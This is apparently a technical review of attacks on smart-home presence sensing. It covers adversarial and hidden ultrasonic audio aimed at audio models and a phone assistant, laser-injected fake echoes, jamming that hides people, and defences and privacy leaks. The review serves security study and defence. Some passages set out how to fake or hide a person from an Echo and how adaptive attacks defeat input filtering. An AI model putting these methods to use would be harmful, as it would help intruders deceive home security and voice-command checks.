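In November 2026, Torp and colleagues tested whether their attacks on everyday sounds would still work when played aloud. They played the perturbed and generated recordings through a small loudspeaker, on a noisy street in Hollywood and inside a car, and recorded the playback with a professional microphone and an iPhone. They then gave the new recordings to several models, including Audio Flamingo 2.

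With the iPhone recordings, the generated sounds made Audio Flamingo 2 output the attacker's chosen label 18% to 19% of the time, compared with 1% to 12% for the perturbed recordings. Some of these successes could be due to chance. Torp and colleagues used one collection with 50 classes and one with ten, so a model that picked wrong labels at random would output the chosen one about 2% of the time in the first and 11% in the second. The rates for the perturbed recordings are therefore close to chance.

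It is hard to tell how much less effective the generated sounds became when played aloud. As files, they produced the chosen label 8% of the time on one collection and 31% on the other, and the rate when played aloud lies between the two.

This is the over-the-air result most relevant to a false presence, because the attack uses everyday sounds and doesn't need access to the target model. The success rate was about one in five, so an attacker would probably have to play several recordings. The experiment did not test a home device, and the researchers turned off the iPhone's AI audio processing. A smart speaker may process sound in ways that weaken the attack.

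### Hidden speech and a commercial phone

In a July 2026 test, *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues attacked a current commercial device, though it was a phone rather than a home speaker. The phone was the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can carry out tasks in other apps. They played hidden spoken commands while the user was talking to the assistant. Some commands were distorted to resemble noise, some were in a dialect or a foreign language, and some used ultrasound.

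People can't hear the ultrasonic version, but the microphone's slightly nonlinear response recreates the speech at audible frequencies in the recording. In tests with 20 volunteers, the phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands, and few volunteers noticed anything. In a separate test at half a metre, average success across all attack types and models fell from 69% with the source directly in front of the device to 28% with the source at a right angle to it.

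These are not adversarial perturbations, because nobody computed them against a model. A classifier that reports a human sound would be correctly labeling what the microphone recorded, but the system would still detect a person who isn't there, just as it would if someone played a recorded cough in an empty room. Unlike the cough, this sound could not be heard by people nearby.

It is unclear whether this would work on a home device, because the effect depends on the microphone and a burglar's ultrasound would have to get through a wall or window. Liu and colleagues say their findings need testing on smart speakers before anyone can generalise them.

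## Attacks on ultrasonic presence sensing

A sound classifier cannot detect a person who sits in silence, but the person's body still reflects ultrasound. An attacker can make an ultrasonic sensor detect a nonexistent person by supplying a false echo. Hiding someone is much harder, because the attacker must remove or mask a real echo. Nobody appears to have published either attack on a commercial presence detector, but in a 2026 study, researchers faked a nonexistent person's breathing on a research system.

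### What an echo reveals

Some devices emit a steady ultrasonic tone. A moving body reflects it at a slightly different frequency, through the same Doppler effect that changes the pitch of a passing siren. For someone moving directly towards the device, the shift is approximately

*Δf = 2fv / c*

where *f* is the frequency of the tone, *v* the person's speed and *c* the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. If the tone is at 32,000 Hz, a person walking at 1 metre per second shifts the echo by 188 Hz. The chest of someone sitting still might move at 5 millimetres per second as they breathe, which shifts the echo by less than 1 Hz. Only movement towards or away from the device counts, so a person walking in a circle around it causes little shift apart from that of their swinging arms and legs.

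Other devices emit chirps, short sounds that rise steadily in frequency, and measure how long each echo takes to return:

*τ = 2R / c*

For a person at a distance *R* of 3 metres, the delay *τ* is 17.6 milliseconds. The device finds the delay by comparing the echo with the chirp it is still emitting. If the chirp rises by 4,000 Hz in a tenth of a second, the echo arrives 706 Hz below the frequency being emitted. When the person moves 10 centimetres closer, this gap shrinks by about 24 Hz, so the device can track small movements over a series of chirps. Google's *How ultrasound sensing makes Nest displays more accessible* describes a display that uses ultrasonic echoes to detect whether someone is near or far.

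### How an Echo decides that a room is empty

Amazon's Echo speakers use the Doppler method. According to Amazon Science's *The science behind ultrasonic motion sensing for Echo*, the loudspeaker emits a signal at 32,000 Hz or higher, and a neural network determines whether a person caused the frequency shifts that the microphones pick up. A simple threshold would not be enough, because fans and curtains also move. A person's echo is messy, since different parts of the body move at different speeds and the walls reflect each echo again.

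Walking is easy to detect, but the echo of someone turning a page is barely stronger than the noise. The device becomes more sensitive after someone walks in so that it can follow their smaller movements. An attacker who hid the moment of entry might leave the device less sensitive, and it could then miss the person for much longer. Amazon Science does not discuss this possibility.

Amazon now says that some Echo models can detect a person who is sitting still and reading. An older Amazon help page, *What Is Ultrasound Motion Detection?*, warned that the sensor might miss such a person.

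The seven-minute wait, which Amazon's *Create an Occupancy Routine* confirms, is also recent. In November 2025, Amazon's British help page still gave about 30 minutes for ultrasound and seven for cameras. Amazon's *Occupancy Routine Isn't Working* still mentions a reset period of up to 30 minutes, so it is unclear whether every device uses the shorter wait. A longer wait makes it harder to hide a person and easier to maintain a false presence. Touching the screen or speaking to Alexa also counts as presence, so hiding a person's ultrasonic echo would not be enough if they used the device.

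Amazon lists speakers, air conditioners, machinery and televisions as possible sources of interference. Music from the Echo itself is a particular problem because bass notes distort the ultrasonic signal and create noise that people can't hear. Amazon Science describes an algorithm that compares the microphones' signals to remove this distortion. None of these pages explains whether the remaining noise makes the device miss people or report people who aren't there.

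### A sonar check on voice commands

If a device only controls the lights, a false detection wastes some electricity. The consequences are more serious if the device uses presence to decide whether to obey a command. *EchoSafe* (Alanwar, Balaji and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a check to stop a compromised television from giving commands to a smart speaker while the residents are out. When the prototype received a critical command, it played a one-second tone and recorded the echoes. It carried out the command only if a classifier detected someone in the room.

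The researchers tested the classifier on 400 recordings from one part of a laboratory, half of them with a person standing there. It was right 93.13% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers moved the furniture between trials, and students talked in the rest of the laboratory throughout. However, 93.13% was the best result from several settings tried on the same data, and they did not test the classifier in a room it hadn't been trained on.

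If the errors were evenly split, the check would accept about 7% of commands given in an empty room. If the errors were also independent, a television that played ten commands would get at least one through about half the time. Limiting the number of attempts would matter as much as improving the classifier.

A compromised television could also attack the check itself by trying to imitate the echoes of an occupied room, since the prototype always used the same audible tone, which a television can play. Alanwar and colleagues suggest using several short random pulses against stronger attackers. They also suggest having residents confirm a command with a secret gesture, but ultrasonic gesture recognition has since proved vulnerable too.

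### Ultrasound made by a laser

Ultrasound is poorly suited to attacks from a distance because air weakens it quickly and glass can block it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From One Form of Energy to Another*, avoided both problems by aiming a laser at a phone's microphone and varying the beam's brightness at an ultrasonic rate. Through the photoacoustic effect, the light repeatedly warmed the microphone's thin diaphragm, making it expand and contract, and the phone recorded the vibration as ultrasound.

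*Light Commands* (2020) showed that lasers can fool voice assistants. A voice assistant accepts a command at any time, but an ultrasonic presence sensor responds to changes in the echo of its own signal. An attacker therefore has to imitate both the signal and the way a moving body would alter it.

Zhang and colleagues attacked three research systems they had rebuilt on phones. Two recognised hand gestures from Doppler shifts, and one measured breathing with chirps. For each system, they tried to disrupt the measurement and, separately, to make the system report a result they chose.

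| System | No attack | Disruption | False result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture recogniser that compares movements with templates | 95% correct | 8% correct | Chosen gesture reported 96% of the time |
| Gesture recogniser with a neural network | 97% correct | 9% correct | Chosen gesture reported 98% of the time |
| Breathing monitor | Typical error of 0.25 breaths per minute | Typical error of 2.8 breaths per minute | Typically within 0.3 breaths per minute of the chosen rate |

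To disrupt the gesture recognisers, the researchers injected the echo pattern of random body movements, which made the recognisers report the wrong gestures. A presence detector only has to detect movement, so the same attack would probably make it more confident that the room was occupied. The disruption results are therefore not evidence that an attacker can cause a false absence.

Disrupting the breathing monitor came closer to hiding someone. The monitor checks for a regular rhythm and gives normal breathing a score close to 1. The attack lowered the average score from 0.97 to 0.05, far below the researchers' threshold of 0.8 for detecting a breathing person. A device that relied only on breathing would have missed the person. But the attack worked by adding fake movement, so a device that also responded to other motion might still have reported someone.

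The false breathing result is the closest published equivalent to a false presence. Zhang and colleagues made the monitor report the steady breathing of a person who did not exist. They could do this without knowing when the phone emitted its chirps because the monitor tracks only changes in distance, not absolute distance. If one fake chirp arrives 0.03 milliseconds later in the phone's cycle than the one before, the imaginary chest appears to have moved about 5 millimetres farther away.

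Because the fake signal's starting distance is left to chance, a device could reject signals that seem to come from outside the room. If the device emits a chirp every tenth of a second, a randomly timed fake could appear anywhere up to 17 metres away. In a room 5 metres deep, about 70% of such fakes would seem to come from beyond the far wall. The check would delay, but not stop, an attacker who could see whether each attempt worked and try again.

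### Fifty metres, with a clear view

The attacks succeeded 96.1% of the time on average across the tasks, even with the laser 50 metres away. Gestures were somewhat harder to attack at long range, but the success rate stayed above 85%. In another test, the researchers attacked a phone through a double-glazed window from a neighbouring building about 20 metres away, and succeeded 94% of the time.

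These rates apply only when the attacker has a clear line of sight to the microphone. To see how often that happens, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people to use a phone in an office, without telling them where to put it. Only six of the phones had a microphone that an attacker could have targeted from outside on the same floor. If the attack succeeded 96% of the time on those six, it would work on about 29% of all the phones. Other floors and buildings would offer more angles. Because the study included only 20 phones, the true share with a clear view could be from 12% to 54%.

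The success rate also depended on the beam's angle. It was at least 95% when the beam was within 30 degrees of pointing straight into the microphone, but fell to 62% at 50 degrees. A smart speaker whose microphones face the ceiling might therefore be hard to attack from a window at the same height, though the study did not test any smart speakers.

### Proposed countermeasures

An opaque cover over the microphone would block the laser, but Zhang and colleagues warn that covers often impair the microphone. They suggest that optical filters could be part of a stronger defence, but they did not test any.

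Another option is for the device to vary the length, spacing or frequency range of its chirps unpredictably, so that an attacker using the old pattern would no longer produce a believable echo. This resembles the random pulses proposed for EchoSafe, and it would help against an ordinary loudspeaker as well as a laser. Too much variation, however, could make the sensor less accurate.

Comparing the signals from several microphones could help detect a laser attack, because a real echo reaches all the microphones in a device, whereas a narrow laser beam hits only one. An attacker could aim a separate beam at each microphone, but every additional beam would make the attack more expensive and harder to align.

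The researchers tested only a software countermeasure, a neural network trained to distinguish normal recordings from attacked ones. They describe it as partial protection. Its AUC was 0.67, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing, so a home device using it would either raise many false alarms or miss many attacks.

### Faking a person near an Echo

To make an Echo detect someone who isn't there, a laser attacker would need a view of the microphone and a signal at the right frequency. Zhang and colleagues worked between 18,000 and 22,000 Hz, well below the Echo's range. By their formula, going from 20,000 to 32,000 Hz would weaken the vibration by only about 4 dB. Finding the right frequency could be more difficult because, according to Amazon Science, each Echo adjusts its signal to its own hardware and to the room. If the attacker's signal were 200 Hz too high, everything in the fake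 echo would seem to approach about 1 metre per second too fast.

The fake movement would also have to look human, since Amazon trained its network to ignore fans and curtains. In the gesture experiments, simple imitations produced the chosen gesture about 70% of the time, compared with 98% for imitations with natural variations in speed and timing. But the attacker in those experiments needed one particular gesture out of six. An Echo should respond to almost any human movement, so a wider range of fake movements should work.

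The Echo's other sensors may make this attack harder. Amazon's *Turn Presence Detection Off or On* says that some devices combine ultrasound with Wi-Fi signals, but doesn't explain how. If the device requires both signals to report a person, even a perfect ultrasonic fake would fail, but if either is enough, the attacker can ignore the Wi-Fi. The algorithm that compares the microphones' signals to remove music might also reject a signal that reaches only one microphone, although Amazon did not design it as a security measure.

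An Echo saves power by not emitting ultrasound for a set period after it detects someone, so an attacker who had faked a detection could stop during that period too. They would then need to fake only one more convincing movement before the routine's waiting time ran out.

An attacker who controls a device inside the home may not need any of this. A compromised robot vacuum cleaner, for example, produces real echoes at every microphone and in the right frequency range. Whether an Echo would mistake it for a person depends on how well Amazon's network has learned to ignore such machines.

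### Why a real person is hard to erase

To cause a false absence, the attacker must deal with the echoes a real person is already producing. Cancelling an echo takes even finer control of phase than cancelling part of a cough, because the wavelength at 32,000 Hz is only 10.6 millimetres. Someone walking towards the sensor at 1 metre per second moves 1 millimetre in a thousandth of a second. This shortens the sound's round trip by 2 millimetres, almost a fifth of a wavelength, so a cancelling sound computed for the old position would make the echo about 1 dB louder instead of removing it.

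To cancel a person's echoes, the attacker would have to track every moving part of the body and the reflections of each part off the walls. The correct cancelling sound would also differ between microphones. A laser does not make this easier, because the attacker would still have to predict each echo before it arrived.

Research on car parking sensors, which measure the delay of short ultrasonic pulses, also shows that adding a false object is easier than hiding a real one. In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Yan, Xu and Liu made cars display nonexistent obstacles. Their preliminary experiments suggested that cancelling ultrasound was feasible, but they said that doing so against a car's sensors would take sophisticated hardware. Cancelling a car's pulses is still simpler than hiding a person walking around a living room, because the pulses have a fixed frequency and a fairly predictable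 pattern.

Noise is a more practical way to hide an echo, but its effect depends on the sensor's design. Yan and colleagues jammed eight types of ultrasonic sensor with a continuous signal. Some reported an object right in front of them because they treated any sufficiently loud ultrasound as an echo. Others reported nothing because they raised their detection threshold to filter out the noise, which filtered out the real echo too. The cars in the study behaved like the second group and stopped warning of obstacles.

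An Echo that adapted to noise in the same way could miss a person while a compromised device in the room played loud ultrasound. This is probably the most realistic way to cause a false absence, and it would use masking noise rather than an adversarial perturbation. The noise would have to continue for the whole waiting time, and a sudden rise in ultrasound is easy to detect. The Echo could then report that its sensor was not working instead of declaring the room empty.

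The remaining method is to stop the sound from returning. Yan and colleagues found that sound-absorbing foam could easily hide a person from a parking sensor. *SoundFence* (2021), a study of defences for such sensors, assumes that an attacker can place absorbing material around the car in advance. Without that material, the attacker can still fake an obstacle or make a real one seem closer. A burglar could conceivably wear absorbing clothes, but would have to cover their whole body well enough to defeat a detector designed to pick up small movements. A resident who doesn't want to be detected can press the Echo's microphone button, which also turns off presence detection.

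## Tests of defences

Published defences often look stronger than they are, because researchers test them with attacks computed before the defence was in place. An attacker could buy the same device, learn how the defence works and compute an adaptive attack, which targets the model and the defence together. Few of the tests in this section included an adaptive attack, and none involved a complete occupancy detector.

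### Training on the worst case

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training tries to make the loss small on the most damaging version of each recording, not on the recording as it is. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, write the goal as finding the parameters *θ* that

*minimise the average, over all recordings, of max L(f(θ, x + δ), y)*

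The maximum is taken over every perturbation *δ* within the limit. Finding it exactly is impractical, so the software runs an attack such as projected gradient descent on each batch of recordings, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions, and repeats.

For the linear detector in the worked example, the worst case has a simple formula. The best perturbation lowers the logit *z* of a real cough by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case loss is

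*log(1 + e^(−z + ε(|w₁| + … + |w₁₆₀₀₀|)))*

With a logit of 2.20 and a drop of 3.2, this gives the loss of 1.31 from the example. Suppose training halves the sum of the weights but keeps the cough's logit at 2.20. The same perturbation then leaves the probability at 0.65 instead of 0.27, and the detector still reports a human sound. However, the detector has to do without many weights that each added a little evidence. This could hurt detection most for quiet sounds such as a page turn, which already provide little evidence.

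### An early defence for smart-home devices

In 2020, Bhattacharya and colleagues extended this method to models small enough for home devices. One task was to recognise ten spoken commands in one-second clips, and the other was to identify 19 kinds of place, such as a bus, a café or a busy street, from three-second clips.

They compressed each model by replacing its large tables of weights with products of smaller ones:

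*W ≈ U × diag(s) × V*

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. If *s* contains 16 numbers, the replacement has only 16,400. The compressed models lost less than 2% of their accuracy in relative terms. As the perturbations grew, error rates rose to as much as 100% for both full and compressed models. Storing the parameters in 8 or 4 bits, another common way to save memory, made a model more vulnerable even to "virtually inaudible" perturbations, while using 16 bits made little difference.

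Another aim of the study was to test whether attacks transfer between full and compressed models, but its published transfer figures compare three different designs, the smallest less than a tenth the size of the largest. Many-step perturbations computed on one design caused error rates of 65% to 99% on the others. However, the perturbation limit was again a loose 0.1 per sample, and without a test of equally loud random noise, it is unclear how many of the errors were due to transfer and how many to masking.

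To make the compressed models more robust, the researchers added random noise to *s* after every training step. The finished model also draws new noise each time it runs, so the same recording gets slightly different probabilities. The device averages several runs, and about three were enough. Training minimised a weighted sum of three terms:

*total loss = α × error on clean sound + β × disagreement between runs + γ × change under attack*

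The middle term, the consistency loss, keeps the noisy versions of the model close to one another, so that averaging a few of them gives a stable answer.

In tests on audio files, this defence worked better than three existing methods against one-step attacks, but it was less effective against large perturbations computed in twenty steps. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute part of its strength to the noise, which makes the gradients hard to estimate. An adaptive attacker can cancel the noise by averaging the gradients over many runs, but they don't report whether their test attacks did this.

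The researchers then tried the attacks in a room. One loudspeaker played recorded commands and another played perturbations 15 dB quieter, while two microphones, one better and one cheaper, recorded the result. Each loudspeaker stood either next to the microphones or some metres away. The table averages the published error rates over two types of model and, in the rows with an attack, over two attacks designed to cause any wrong answer.

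| Commands | Attack | Better microphone, ordinary model | Better microphone, defended model | Cheaper microphone, ordinary model | Cheaper microphone, defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | None | 8% | 8% | 13% | 13% |
| Far | None | 26% | 28% | 61% | 30% |
| Near | Far | 20% | 20% | 28% | 23% |
| Far | Far | 66% | 55% | 72% | 60% |
| Near | Near | 68% | 64% | 82% | 76% |
| Far | Near | 85% | 89% | 93% | 98% |

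Position affected the results far more than the defence did. Across all the attacks in the table, the defence lowered the average error rate only from 64% to 61%, and it made the result worse in 13 of the 32 comparisons. Each comparison used 128 clips, so small differences could be due to chance.

Even the largest improvement came because the training made the model better at recognising distant commands, not at resisting the attack. With the cheaper microphone and both loudspeakers far away, the training cut the error rate under attack from 72% to 60%. Without an attack, it cut the rate from 61% to 30%. The attack therefore added about 11 percentage points to the ordinary model's error rate and about 30 to the defended model's.

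Making a model output a specific wrong command was much harder and worked at most 34% of the time. Even successful attacks would not necessarily hide the person speaking, as with other attacks on spoken commands.

### What adversarial training costs

Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, tested adversarial training on everyday sounds such as sirens, drilling and children playing. They trained six network designs on four kinds of spectrogram from two public collections. In every case, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean sounds, by between 7 and 29 percentage points. They then recomputed their attacks against the defended networks. With no limit on perturbation size, the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but they needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large.

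Adversarial training can improve a classifier's performance on clean sound, as Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. They trained two networks on recordings that each focused on one bird, then tested them on outdoor recordings in which several species often called at once. Average precision rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and to 0.42 for the other. The gains were largest on a noisy set of recordings that differed markedly from the training data. An occupancy detector trained on synthetic scenes faces a similar change when it is used in a real home, so it might also benefit, but nobody has tested this.

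Training on one-step perturbations gave the networks little protection against ten-step attacks, however. The training perturbations had a limit of 0.1, measured on the spectrogram. Ten-step attacks with half that limit left the networks with less than 1% of their clean performance. With a tenth of the training limit, the defended networks kept 10% to 15%, compared with 2% to 3% for the undefended ones.

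Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kind of change the developers chose. A model trained to withstand faint perturbations does not learn from this to reject a recorded cough or a generated sound that resembles footsteps. The 2025 survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* concludes that defences in this field generalise poorly across types of attack.

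### Changing the sound before the model receives it

It takes less work to leave the model unchanged and try to disrupt the perturbation by filtering, resampling or smoothing the input, or by adding a little noise.

Besides resampling, Su and colleagues tried three such changes on their attacked recordings. The table gives the attack's success rate, counted in target cells.

| Change to the recording | CRNN | ATST-SED |
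|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 92% |
| Lower sampling rate, then restored | 72% | 51% |
| Random noise | 80% | 81% |
| Each sample replaced by the average of three neighbours | 71% | 63% |
| Each sample replaced by the median of three neighbours | 76% | 57% |

Even the best of these defences left half the attack working on ATST-SED. Random noise also raised the share of accidental changes on the CRNN from 5% to 9%. Su and colleagues don't report recomputing the attack to account for the defences, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

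To see why, write the change as a function *g*. The original attacker looked for a perturbation that raises the loss of *f(x + δ)*, but the defended device computes *f(g(x + δ))*. A test with old attack files measures only whether *g* happens to disrupt a perturbation designed without it. An adaptive attacker instead looks for the *δ* that

*maximises L(f(g(x + δ)), y)*

An attacker can compute gradients through a filter as easily as through the network, because a filter is simple arithmetic. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradients over many draws of the noise. Rounding the audio samples provides no useful gradient, but the attacker can substitute a smooth function that behaves similarly, or estimate the gradients from the model's outputs.

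Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of test on systems that recognise people by their voices. They tried 22 ways of changing the input, and most became ineffective once the attacker adapted. Some audio compression formats remained effective against the smooth-substitute method. Most of the randomised changes also resisted adaptive black-box attacks, which matters in homes because the attacker rarely has access to the model. Combining adversarial training with a compressed version of the model's input features worked best. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised accuracy by 13.62% under a fully informed attacker and made the attack take about a hundred times as much effort. Other combinations did not always help.

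### Newer ways to clean the sound

Recent defences often use diffusion models, which add noise to a recording and then reconstruct a clean version. *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes filtering, compression and smoothing as easy to use but ineffective, and diffusion as the most effective method on spoken commands.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment that examined the components of a purification system. The results suggest that the sophisticated component contributes little to the defence. The experiment measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

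| Processing, at the lightest setting | Ordinary recordings | Attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| Noise and reconstruction | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| Noise only | 2.80% | 4.05% |
| The same step without the noise | 1.25% | 69.35% |

The noise provided nearly all the protection, and it more than doubled the errors on ordinary recordings. In a home, the extra errors would probably occur on the quietest sounds, such as a page turn.

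Su and colleagues' 2025 test appears to be the most direct recent evidence on defences for sound event detection, though all its methods came from other tasks. They suggest combining several models and making more use of context, but did not test either as a defence. The newest work mostly concerns speech. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) adapts purification, which cleans adversarial noise from the input, to recognising fake voices. It warns that cleaning designed to help speech recognition can remove the evidence another task needs. A cleaner trained on speech might likewise remove the rustle of clothing as noise.

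### Recognising that someone has altered the sound

A device could also try to detect the attack rather than repair the recording. *WaveGuard* (2021) transcribes each recording twice, once unchanged and once after a change such as filtering. The two transcripts are similar for ordinary speech but often very different for an attacked recording. The method correctly classified at least 95% of recordings as attacked or clean in tests with three attacks that forced a transcript chosen by the attacker, but only 83% to 92% in tests with a universal perturbation. This lower accuracy is a drawback in a home, because someone who wants to hide unpredictable sounds needs a universal perturbation.

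These tests used attacks that took no account of the defence. Attacks adapted to the defence could easily bypass the simpler changes, according to *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which reviews earlier defences. *WaveGuard* found two changes that were harder to bypass. One rebuilds the sound from a mel spectrogram, and the other from a model of the human vocal tract. To bypass the mel version, the attacker had to add clearly audible noise, but this would not deter a burglar in an empty house because nobody would be there to hear it. The vocal-tract version suits speech but not sounds such as a closing drawer.

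*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) had already shown that adaptive attacks could get past changes such as rounding the samples, even though rounding exposed all 25 attacked recordings in one test.

Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, searched the network for groups of units with unusually strong responses. Their detector reached an AUC of 0.98 on one speech recogniser but only 0.76 on another, and both figures come from the best of four layers. They argue that an adaptive attack would take an enormous amount of computing, but they did not try one.

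A home detector would have less to compare before and after filtering than a speech recogniser. A transcript contains dozens of letters that can change, whereas a human-sound score is one number, and filtering may also change the score of a real but faint sound. The device would also need a safe response to an alert. If it ignored suspicious audio, an attacker could hide a person by making every recording look suspicious. If it treated suspicious audio as a sign of a person, the attacker could keep an empty room marked as occupied. It would be safer to keep the last known state and tell the resident that the sensor may be unreliable.

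### Telling a person from a loudspeaker

A recorded cough contains nothing unusual for these methods to detect, so the device would have to recognise that the sound came from a loudspeaker. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2022) presents a way to do this for voice commands, using the ring of microphones in a smart speaker.

Each microphone receives the sound at a slightly different strength. At each frequency, the system measures how much the logarithms of these strengths differ:

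*fingerprint = standard deviation of (log y₁, log y₂, …, log y_N)*

Here *y₁* to *y_N* are the strengths at the *N* microphones. On a ring of six, the spread of distances from the source to the microphones is nearly the same in every direction, so the fingerprint depends mostly on what produced the sound and little on where it came from. A mouth and throat radiate sound differently from a loudspeaker's diaphragm, and a small neural network learns the difference from the fingerprint and two other sets of features.

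The researchers tested the system with 20 people, 14 playback devices and microphone boards similar to those in commercial speakers. It was right 99.84% of the time, accepting 13 of 22,539 played commands and rejecting 40 of 10,241 live ones. Accuracy was lower in harder conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People and devices included in training | 99.84% |
| A different room | 99.30% |
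| People not included in training | 92.97% |
| Background noise at 65 dB | 86.3% |

For one unfamiliar person, accuracy fell to 75%. The system caught all 200 recordings from two adversarial attacks, but those attacks were designed to fool speech and speaker recognition. A third attack reshaped the sound to get past single-microphone loudspeaker detectors, and the system caught 93% to 100% of those recordings, depending on the playback device. The study included no attack designed against the array fingerprint itself.

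This kind of check could limit false presence. If a television played a cough in an empty room, the device could attribute the sound to a loudspeaker and leave the room marked as empty. However, the experiments covered only spoken commands. The method might extend to coughs, which also come from the throat, but footsteps and closing doors would need different training.

The check does not prevent false absence, because it runs only after the device has detected a voice, to test whether that voice is live. If an attack hides the voice, the check never runs. The check could also make false absence more common, because the device would ignore any real person whose voice it mistook for a loudspeaker. Burglars are especially likely to benefit from this error, since the system has not been trained on their voices.

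### Combining sound with other sensors

A separate motion, radar or door sensor gives the device evidence that an altered sound can't change. How much this helps depends on whether the device reports a person when either sensor detects one or only when both do.

Suppose a sound detector misses a person 20% of the time and reports one in an empty room 5% of the time. A motion sensor has error rates of 10% and 2%. If the errors are independent, accepting either signal gives

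*false absence = 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%*

*false presence = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 7%*

The table adds the worst case, in which an attacker controls the sound detector's answer completely but can't affect the motion sensor.

| Rule for reporting a person | False absence | False absence, attacker hides all sounds | False presence | False presence, attacker fakes a sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 20% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
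| Either sensor is enough | 2% | 10% | 7% | 100% |
| Both must agree | 28% | 100% | 0.1% | 2% |

Accepting either signal protects against false absence but lets the attacker fake a person through whichever sensor is easier to fool. Requiring both signals makes a person harder to fake but lets the attacker hide one by fooling either sensor. Neither rule protects against both attacks, so the choice should depend on what the device controls. Accepting either signal suits lights and heating, while a presence check on sensitive voice commands, such as EchoSafe's, should require both.

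The 2% figure for false absence is probably too low, because the sensors' errors are not independent. Someone asleep or reading makes little sound and hardly moves, so both sensors may miss them. A radar sensitive enough to detect breathing would pair better with a microphone than a simple motion sensor would. Ultrasound would also help, but the attacker may be able to jam it with the same loudspeaker that masks the sounds.

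A door sensor helps by limiting when the occupancy state can change. If someone was home a minute ago and no outside door has opened since, they are almost certainly still there, however quiet the room is. An attacker would then have to fake a departure as well as hide the person's sounds. This works best for someone who lives alone. In a larger household, the door may open because one person leaves while another stays in bed, and the device must then rely on sound to detect someone who is silent.

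## What presence sensing reveals, and perturbation used for privacy

Adding motion, radar and door sensors makes a detector harder to fool, but the extra sensors also collect more data about the people at home. Someone with access to the system's data might learn what people said, who was speaking, or when they were home. Protecting one of these does not necessarily protect the others. The record of when people are home is the hardest to protect, because a presence detector is designed to produce it.

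### Words disappear but voices remain

Chae and Son measured how much speech an attacker could recover from the data their device sends to its server. They assumed that the attacker had obtained this data, for example by breaking into the server, and knew how the encoder worked. They tested the encoder on audiobook recordings by speakers who were not in its training data.

An attempt to recover the words used a neural network to rebuild a spectrogram from the transmitted numbers. Software turned the spectrogram back into sound, and a speech recogniser transcribed it. Further attempts used other networks to identify which of 40 people was speaking and to determine the speaker's sex.

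| Data the device sends | Words recovered | Speaker identified | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel spectrogram, 100 columns per second | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| Average and spread of each band, once per second | 0.8% | 98% | 89% |
| Embedding of 32 numbers | 0.9% | 77% | 82% |
| The same, with noise-floor normalisation | 0.7% | 69% | 75% |
| Normalised, and trained to hide the speaker | 0.5% | 55% | 60% |
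| Normalised, with only 8 numbers | 0.1% | 47% | 67% |
| Class probabilities only, normalised and trained to hide the speaker | 0.1% | 38% | 60% |
| Guessing | – | 2.5% | 53% |

The recogniser did almost as well on sound rebuilt from the log-mel spectrogram as on the original recordings. Uploading spectrograms would therefore protect speech hardly better than uploading the audio.

Averaging over a second removes most of the words because it removes the order of the sounds. "Cat" and "tack" contain roughly the same sounds in opposite orders, so their averages are similar. A voice's pitch range and timbre change much less during a sentence, which is probably why they survive. The encoder also combines its measurements over the whole second, and Chae and Son found the same pattern in its embeddings. They point out that their result shows only that their own attack failed to recover the words,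 and a better one might succeed.

Three changes made speakers harder to identify without noticeably reducing the AUC for human sounds. The first was training the encoder against a speaker-recognition network. The second, shrinking the embedding, helped more. The third was sending only the 16 class probabilities, which the server needs anyway to calculate the human-sound score.

Combining protections can make some private information easier to infer. When the researchers trained the 8-number embedding to hide the speaker's identity, identification fell from 47% to 34%, but the attacker's accuracy at inferring the speaker's sex rose from 67% to 86%. The embedding also became worse at detecting human sounds.

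The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The speech was clean and recorded close to the microphone, and the attacker had labelled recordings of all 40 candidates. In a living room, echoes and the television would make the voices less clear, and Chae and Son have not tested the attack under those conditions.

A real attacker would have other advantages. Most households have far fewer than 40 members, so there would be fewer people to tell apart, and the attacker could combine guesses from many utterances. Suppose the attacker identifies each utterance correctly 38% of the time, and the errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 39 people. After 20 utterances from the same person, the most frequent guess would almost always be right. Real errors would be less evenly spread, since some voices sound alike.

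None of these changes hides when people are home, because the server calculates that. The class probabilities also give whoever controls the server a second-by-second log of coughs, laughter and slamming doors. Over several weeks, that log could reveal an illness or a regular visitor, even though it contains no speech.

### Presence inferred from network traffic

An attacker may not need access to the server to learn when people are home. *Fine-hearing Google Home* (Caputo et al., 2020) explains that encryption does not hide how much data a smart speaker sends or how large its packets are. *Deep Adversarial Learning on Google Home devices* (Ranieri et al., 2021) cites earlier research that used such clues to infer that someone was present even when they were not talking to the speaker.

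Ranieri and colleagues recorded the traffic of a Google Home Mini with its microphone off, with it on in a quiet room, and with it on in a noisy room. They also played spoken requests for media, travel information and general information. Their classifiers used 12 statistics, such as the number of packets and the time between them. With enough packets, the classifiers identified the type of request with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

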